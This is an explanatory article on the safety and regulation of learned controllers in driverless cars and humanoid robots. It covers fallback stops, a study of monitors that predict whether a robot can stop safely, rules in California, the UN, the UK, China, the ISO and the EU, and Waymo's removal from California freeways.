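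Claims Journal quotes Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, who wouldn't call either approach safer. Nissan, which plans to use Wayve's system, calls it the "most advanced" but finds it hard to see how the system makes decisions. NVIDIA combines the two approaches in its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where an end-to-end system handles the main driving and a conventional safety system runs in parallel.

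### Stopping a car safely

If a monitor rejects the car's path, the car needs a fallback path that leads to what engineers call a *minimum risk condition*. This usually means being stopped at the side of the road. But a car that has lost its cameras may be unable to find a safe place to pull over, and may have to stop in its lane.

A stationary car is a hazard to the traffic behind it. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², travels 45 metres before braking and another 75 metres before stopping, for a total of 120 metres. If the car has stopped just beyond a bend and is visible from only 80 metres, that driver must swerve or hit it. In the October 2025 freeway crash described in the previous section, an SUV swerved around a stopped Waymo and hit a pickup truck.

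On slower city streets, a stopped car is more likely to block traffic. Mao and colleagues cite a 2023 news report about a Waymo that brought San Francisco's rush-hour traffic to a halt. Continuing slowly to a better stopping place can therefore be safer, but only if the car still has enough working sensors, computing power and steering to get there.

A company can also withdraw its cars from roads where they have had problems. Waymo temporarily stopped running driverless cars on US motorways in November 2026 after a series of incidents (Robinson, 2026, *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*).

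### Why can't a humanoid simply switch off?

The standard emergency stop for an industrial machine cuts the power. A robot arm bolted to the floor can then hold its position with brakes, but a humanoid collapses because it needs its motors to stay upright.

Locking the joints wouldn't solve the problem either, because a robot that freezes mid-step tips over like a pole. If its centre of mass is 1 metre above the ground, its lean roughly doubles every 0.22 seconds once it is tipping, so it hits the floor or a person in about a second.

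A humanoid therefore has to make a controlled movement to stop. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping industrial robots halfway through an action can also create risks. The article recommends testing them by choosing random moments to withdraw their permission to act and comparing what they do with an approved plan.

### Predicting whether a robot can stop

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to predict whether a humanoid could stop safely at any given moment. The robot, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, had to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and put it down. If somebody triggered a stop, a separate fallback policy took over and tried to bring the robot into a stable standing position with its arms in a set posture.

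The researchers count a state as safely stoppable if the fallback is likely enough to reach this position in time without a fall, a collision or a joint moving beyond its limit. A better fallback therefore makes more states safely stoppable.

#### How the monitor learns

Testing thousands of emergency stops on a real humanoid would destroy it, so the team ran them in simulation.

1. The robot carries out its normal task while the computer records its states.
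2. The simulator restarts from selected states and runs the fallback. It labels a state safe if the robot reaches the standing position and unsafe if it falls or hits something.
3. The network trains on these examples to predict how likely a stop is to succeed.
4. The team records more runs of the task and tests more states where the network has been making mistakes, and fewer where the answer is obvious. Then it trains the network again.

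Most states in the task are easy to classify as safe or unsafe, so the last step concentrates the simulations near the boundary between the two, where each example is more informative.

#### What the tests found

The table compares this targeted method, called PRISM, with sampling each run evenly. The last two columns show how many of the safe and unsafe states each monitor classified correctly.

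| Test | Sampling | Runs used | States labelled | Safe states | Unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulated robot | Even | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulated robot | Even | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real robot's states | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot's states | Even | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Real robot's states | Even | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

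When both methods used the same 54 simulated runs, PRISM nearly matched the accuracy of even sampling while using about 42% fewer labelled states. Its larger advantage over the 30-run version is harder to interpret because PRISM also used more varied runs. In simulation, PRISM still missed about one in eight unsafe states.

In this task, the risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and low while it walked. Unsafe stops typically happened when the robot's legs stood still and its upper body hit something. Keeping the robot balanced wasn't enough to make a stop safe, because the fallback policy had no information about the surroundings and could move an arm into a nearby object.

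At the strictest setting Sun and colleagues list, the monitor recognised 99.4% of unsafe states but also rejected 38% of safe ones. If every rejection triggered a stop, the robot could hardly finish a job. A middle setting classified about 94% of each correctly.

The monitor worked well when joint damping and motor response changed, but not when the floor had more grip than in training. Its accuracy on unsafe states then fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. With more grip, the feet can't slip slightly as the robot brakes, so the robot may tip over the edge of its feet. This failure is easy to overlook because an engineer might expect more grip to be safer.

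The hardware test covered five new runs of the task on a real G1. The monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but rejected 30% of the safe ones. However, the researchers only simulated what would have happened if the robot had stopped, using its recorded states. The test therefore shows that the monitor can handle states from a real robot, but not that the fallback would have succeeded on one. The team also hasn't yet connected the monitor to the software that switches controllers.

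Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, an industrial reliability level, but their evidence doesn't establish this. An emergency stop also depends on the sensors, the computer and the fallback, and accuracy on simulated states doesn't measure how reliably these work together.

### Keeping people out of reach

An emergency stop normally starts when a person presses a button. A *protective stop* starts automatically, for example when a scanner detects somebody approaching. The scanner has to react while the person is still far enough away, and a simple estimate of the necessary distance is

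person's travel + robot's travel + the robot's reach if it falls

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot walks towards the person at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the robot takes another second to slow to a stop. In those 1.2 seconds, the person covers 1.92 metres and the robot 0.7 metres. If the robot is 1.8 metres tall and could fall forwards, the scanner has to detect the person at least 4.4 metres away, before any allowance for measurement errors. Without the risk of a fall, 2.6 metres plus the reach of the robot's arms would be enough.

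When a robot can no longer avoid falling, its controller may still be able to make the fall less dangerous. A 100 kg robot with its centre of mass 1 metre above the ground has about 980 joules of potential energy. If it first crouches under control to half that height, about half of that energy remains for the impact. It could also try to fall away from people, but it would need to detect where they are. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists control methods for falls and hardware failures among recent research trends.

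External devices, such as a scanner at the entrance to the work area or a wireless stop button, can protect people when the robot's perception fails because they don't rely on its cameras. A wireless device needs a further safeguard, because an interrupted connection could block the stop signal. The robot can instead monitor a regular signal from the device and stop when it no longer arrives.

None of these devices can keep the robot upright while it stops. On a robot like Digit, whose learned motor cortex handles balance in every task, a controlled stop may depend on the same network that has gone wrong. If the stop fails and the robot falls, a barrier that keeps people beyond its falling distance still protects them.

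## Who decides whether a learned controller may be deployed, and what is still withheld?

Rules partly determine whether a humanoid must work behind a fence and which streets a driverless car may use, but almost none of these rules mention RL. Road authorities judge how the whole car behaves, regardless of how its developer trained it. The main exception is European machinery law, which from January 2027 sets extra requirements for safety functions that rely on machine learning.

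### Permission to drive without a human

| Place | Who decides | Status in late 2026 | Subject of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), through permits | New rules since April 2026 | Behaviour of the whole car |
| United States | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles; NHTSA can require recalls | In force | Equipment and safety defects |
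| Countries applying UN Regulation No. 185 | National approval authorities | Adopted in June 2026 but not yet in force | The driving system and the company's safety management |
| United Kingdom | The government, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law passed; main scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Whether the car drives safely and legally |
| China | The industry ministry for car models, cities for driverless services | A few approvals; mandatory standards in preparation | The driving system |

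In California, a company first tests with a human driver on board, then without one, and finally applies to carry the public. The California DMV announced an overhaul of these rules on 28 April 2026 that also opened the state to heavy driverless trucks (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Companies need a safety case and up to 500,000 miles of testing, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

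Even the highest mileage requirement proves little by itself. By the rule of three, 500,000 miles without a crash would rule out only rates above one crash per 167,000 miles. That limit is about three times the average American driver's rate of roughly one police-reported crash per 515,000 miles, so most of the argument has to come from the safety case.

California has also changed how it enforces traffic law after granting a permit. Since 1 July 2026, police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when there is no driver to ticket, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

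The US federal government doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that a vehicle meets the federal equipment standards, and NHTSA can act later if it finds a safety defect. A recall for faulty driving software usually means sending an update to the whole fleet. NHTSA doesn't need to know whether the fault came from RL, imitation learning or ordinary code.

#### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, such as the UK, Japan and EU members. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other version, a Global Technical Regulation,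 also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

A manufacturer must present a safety case and run a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling hazards. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance figure that every car must reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on the safety case and on reports from cars in service than on pass-or-fail tests. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, calls the approach technology-neutral, so a car trained with RL goes through the same process as any other.

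The quality of the assessors therefore matters, because two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether its assumptions are reasonable, and there is no agreed numerical standard to settle the disagreement. The FIA, a motoring federation, regards the rules as a beginning and not as proof that the technology works (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

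Regulation No. 185 has been adopted but is not yet in force. Governments normally have six months to object, so it can take effect around the start of 2027 at the earliest. Even then, it won't bind a country that has objected or has chosen not to apply it from that date (United Nations, 2026).

#### The UK and China

The safety principles under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than average human driving. Waymo's published comparisons use the average driver, so they don't directly show whether its cars would meet that standard. The Act became law in May 2024, but the main approval scheme depends on detailed regulations. The government planned to allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

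China approves self-driving features in narrow steps. In December 2025 the industry ministry cleared the first two car models with Level 3 features, in which the car drives itself but a human must take over when asked. One model could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing, both on specified roads. Companies that run driverless taxis need permission from the cities where they operate. In September 2025 the ministry also published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance and proposed applying it from 2027. Like the UN rules, China's approvals concern what the car does within set conditions.

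### How Waymo lost access to California's freeways

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Another driver's video of the attempt spread widely on social media, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

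On 11 November the DMV ordered Waymo to keep its driverless cars off California's freeways. It said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering places where people were working, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The order became public on 17 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that it restricts two permits, one for public service and one for driverless testing. The cars may still use city streets.

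Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country to evaluate its performance. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo points out that the incidents the DMV cited caused no injuries or collisions.

The DMV's main complaint was that this had happened before.

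| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Waymo pauses freeway driving in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction zones |
| June | Waymo recalls thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones |
| 5 November | Three cars enter the closure on Route 101 |
| 11 November | The DMV bars driverless Waymos from California's freeways |
| 17 November | The order becomes public, and Waymo's nationwide pause is reported |
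| 20 November | Waymo announces two more recalls |

In June, Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis after some entered freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). By November, Waymo had identified the fault, worked on it and returned to the freeways, but its cars still drove into a closure. A repair that works in the cases engineers have collected may not work for a new arrangement of cones and signs.

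Waymo's two November recalls each cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and the other concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 such entries in the recall filing and says Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways for now because it has no final repair.

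None of these accounts traces the failures to RL. The DMV describes what the cars did, but several parts of the system could be responsible. The perception software may have missed the cones, the map may not have included the closure, or the driving model may have recognised the closure and still produced the wrong path. Imitation learning could have produced the same fault if the training contained too few closures. Waymo's separate validation layer evidently didn't prevent the entries, perhaps because it also failed to detect the closures or had no rule against driving into them.

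Crash statistics don't capture incidents like these, because a car that drives through a work site without touching anyone adds crash-free miles to the record. The DMV acted on the danger before anyone was hurt. To get its freeway permission back, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

### Why driver assistance reaches the market sooner

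Momenta's software runs in more than 800,000 private cars, while Waymo's driverless fleet has 4,488 vehicles. Legal responsibility explains much of the difference. At Level 2 the human is still the driver, so a manufacturer can sell a system before it is good enough to drive alone.

Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and the human catches 999 of every 1,000 mistakes. The remaining mistakes would cause one crash per million miles. Without the human, the system would have to be a thousand times more reliable to do as well. If the human stops paying close attention and catches only 99 in 100, there would be a crash every 100,000 miles. People have less reason to watch a system that rarely needs help, so supervision can get worse as the software improves.

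Regulators have responded mostly with rules on driver monitoring. The UN's separate regulation for driver assistance, No. 171, requires the system to check whether the driver is engaged. China's draft standard also covers driver monitoring, but neither document is aimed at RL.

A manufacturer can be held liable even when the driver is also at fault. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot system and had admitted looking for a dropped phone. A manufacturer that advertises its system as nearly self-driving may find it harder to argue that the driver should have known not to rely on it.

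### Robots that must balance have no standard of their own

Industrial robots don't usually need a government permit. Manufacturers and employers instead rely on safety standards, which are voluntary in principle but which courts, insurers and inspectors can judge a machine against. According to a proposal to the standards organisation ISO, three existing standards each leave out part of what a humanoid does.

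| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, revised in 2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from a robot that moves around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that must balance |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, such as those for personal care | Industrial workplaces |

The 2025 version of ISO 10218 added guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on contact force and pressure. Those limits were developed for robot arms and are less useful for a 100 kg machine that can fall on someone.

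ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. According to ISO, it will set requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they have legs, wheels or something else. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026. In Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, a member of the working group says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. ISO excludes balancing machines from a parallel draft for other mobile robots, so that draft won't fill the gap in the meantime.

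The new standard covers balance, regardless of the type of controller. A humanoid under MPC would be assessed on the same questions as one with a learned policy. The standard applies only to industrial sites, so it won't determine whether a humanoid may work in a home.

This gap does not stop companies from selling or using balancing robots, and Spot has been on sale for years. But employers have no agreed test for showing that a humanoid can work safely beside people. Keeping the robot behind a fence or a scanner is easier to justify because safety engineers have long experience with both. Distance also protects people if the robot falls while stopping. Most humanoids now at work are therefore kept apart from people.

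Agility promises to change this with Digit 5, which it plans for 2027 and intends for use near people without a fenced cell. If both schedules hold, the robot will reach customers about a year before the standard does, and Agility will have to persuade each customer's safety assessors with its own evidence. It would help them to know how often the robot falls near people, how far away it detects them, and how reliably it can stop and stay upright, none of which a demonstration of Digit walking past a worker would show.

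### What Europe asks of machines that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, number 2023/1230, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can still assess most machines themselves. Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that six categories need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Two of the six concern learning:

- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions
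- machines with such systems built in.

The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that this group of products must have an outside assessment. Manufacturers can avoid it for a second, less strictly regulated group by fully applying suitable standards.

The regulation also forbids a self-evolving control system from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Software that ensures a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

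#### Does a finished policy count as "self-evolving"?

Most policies in this field stop learning before the robot reaches a customer, so on a plain reading they no longer evolve. But Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for a broader interpretation based on what the system can do. Under this interpretation, a system trained before release could still count as evolving if its design lets it adapt its behaviour using what it learned. The adaptation module on the Unitree A1 would be hard to classify because it estimates friction and load while its network stays fixed.

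The European Commission's guide to the regulation may help, but IBF Solutions reports that it is due in the last quarter of 2026 and that only some draft chapters, dated 18 October, are available. Manufacturers may therefore have very little time to use the guide before the rules apply.

Whether a policy ensures a *safety function* matters just as much. A neural network that detects people and triggers a protective stop clearly does, and so would a monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can stop safely. A walking policy is harder to classify. Its purpose is to move the robot, but if it fails, the robot may fall on someone. Agility describes Digit's motor cortex as an "always on" safety layer, which would support treating it as a safety function, though marketing language alone wouldn't decide the question.

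Even when an outside assessment is required, it may cover only a small part of the robot. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, advises assessors to examine the embedded learning system, not the complete machine. An assessor could therefore approve a person detector without judging whether the robot stays upright after the detector stops it. The manufacturer remains responsible for that part.

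Some of the regulation's ordinary requirements may be harder for a humanoid to meet than those about learning. The instructions must state the conditions in which the machine remains stable, including during foreseeable breakdowns. There must also be a way to disconnect the machine from all energy sources, although certain circuits may stay connected, for example to hold parts in place, if the manufacturer takes special steps to protect operators. A robot that collapses without power needs careful design to meet these requirements, whether or not its controller is learned.

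#### How this fits with the AI Act

Until July 2026, a machine with a high-risk AI system was subject to both machinery rules and the EU's AI Act, which overlapped. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed most of the overlap. It entered into force on 27 July and made the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Commission must add requirements equivalent to those of the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

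The same law narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for convenience, automation or better performance don't count. This is clearer for developers, but it makes the classification depend heavily on how they describe their product. A provider could present a walking policy as automation even though people's safety depends on it.

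Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change and calls the wait until August 2028 a "two-year limbo". The criticism is only partly fair. The AI Act's high-risk rules for other regulated products now start on the same date, so moving machinery out of the Act didn't by itself create the wait. The Machinery Regulation's own requirements for self-evolving systems begin in January 2027. But the article is right that voluntary standards can't replace legal duties in the meantime, and the content of the future requirements is still unknown.

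### Liability, cost and usefulness

A company may have permission to deploy a controller and still decide against it. When there is no human driver, the cost of a crash falls more directly on the companies involved. Under British law, the insurer first compensates the victim of a car that was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. This gives manufacturers a reason to freeze a policy before release, even where one that kept adapting might work better.

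A single accident can also help end a business. In October 2023 a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

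For humanoids, the simplest obstacle may be that they don't yet do enough work to justify their cost. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, lasts four years and needs $15,000 of maintenance a year. That is $40,000 a year, or $10 an hour over 4,000 working hours. If the robot works half as fast as a person, the work a person does in an hour costs $20. If the fence, installation and supervision add another $20,000 a year, that rises to $30, which is more than many warehouse workers earn.

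The figures are only illustrative, but the fence matters commercially because it adds to the cost and stops the robot from moving freely between jobs, which is one of the main reasons to give it legs. On a flat warehouse floor, a wheeled robot with a stable base can often do the carrying. It doesn't fall over when the power is cut, and established standards cover it. Legs are easier to justify on stairs or rough ground, where Spot already works.

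### Are the gates too slow or too loose?

Waymo's crash record gives people who find approval too slow a strong argument. Its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers in the same areas. If that difference is accurate, about three more injury crashes happen for every million miles of city driving that people do because a Waymo permit is delayed. The argument applies only to Waymo and to conditions like those in its data. The comparison excludes freeways, so it can't show that California was wrong to close them to the company.

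People who think the rules are too loose can also cite Waymo. Its cars had official permission to drive on freeways, and it had already recalled its fleet once, yet workers were still exposed to a known fault. A regulator that required proof of the repair before the cars returned might have prevented the November entries.

Europe has had a similar dispute. In September 2025, industry associations warned in the *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) that authorities might interpret the new machinery requirements differently. They wanted to delay outside assessment of AI systems until at least 24 months after the Commission finished its guidance. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, strongly opposed the delay, and the July 2026 law didn't grant it. The companies reasonably object to being assessed under a term as unclear as "self-evolving",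 but clearer guidance would resolve that without leaving learned safety systems unchecked.

California's order avoids some of the weaknesses of both positions. It withdrew permission for the roads where Waymo had repeatedly failed and left the service running in the city, where the evidence is much better. Deciding when to lift the order will be hard. If Waymo's cars handled 300 varied closures without a mistake, the rule of three would rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but a fleet that passes 10,000 closures a year could still drive into 100 of them.
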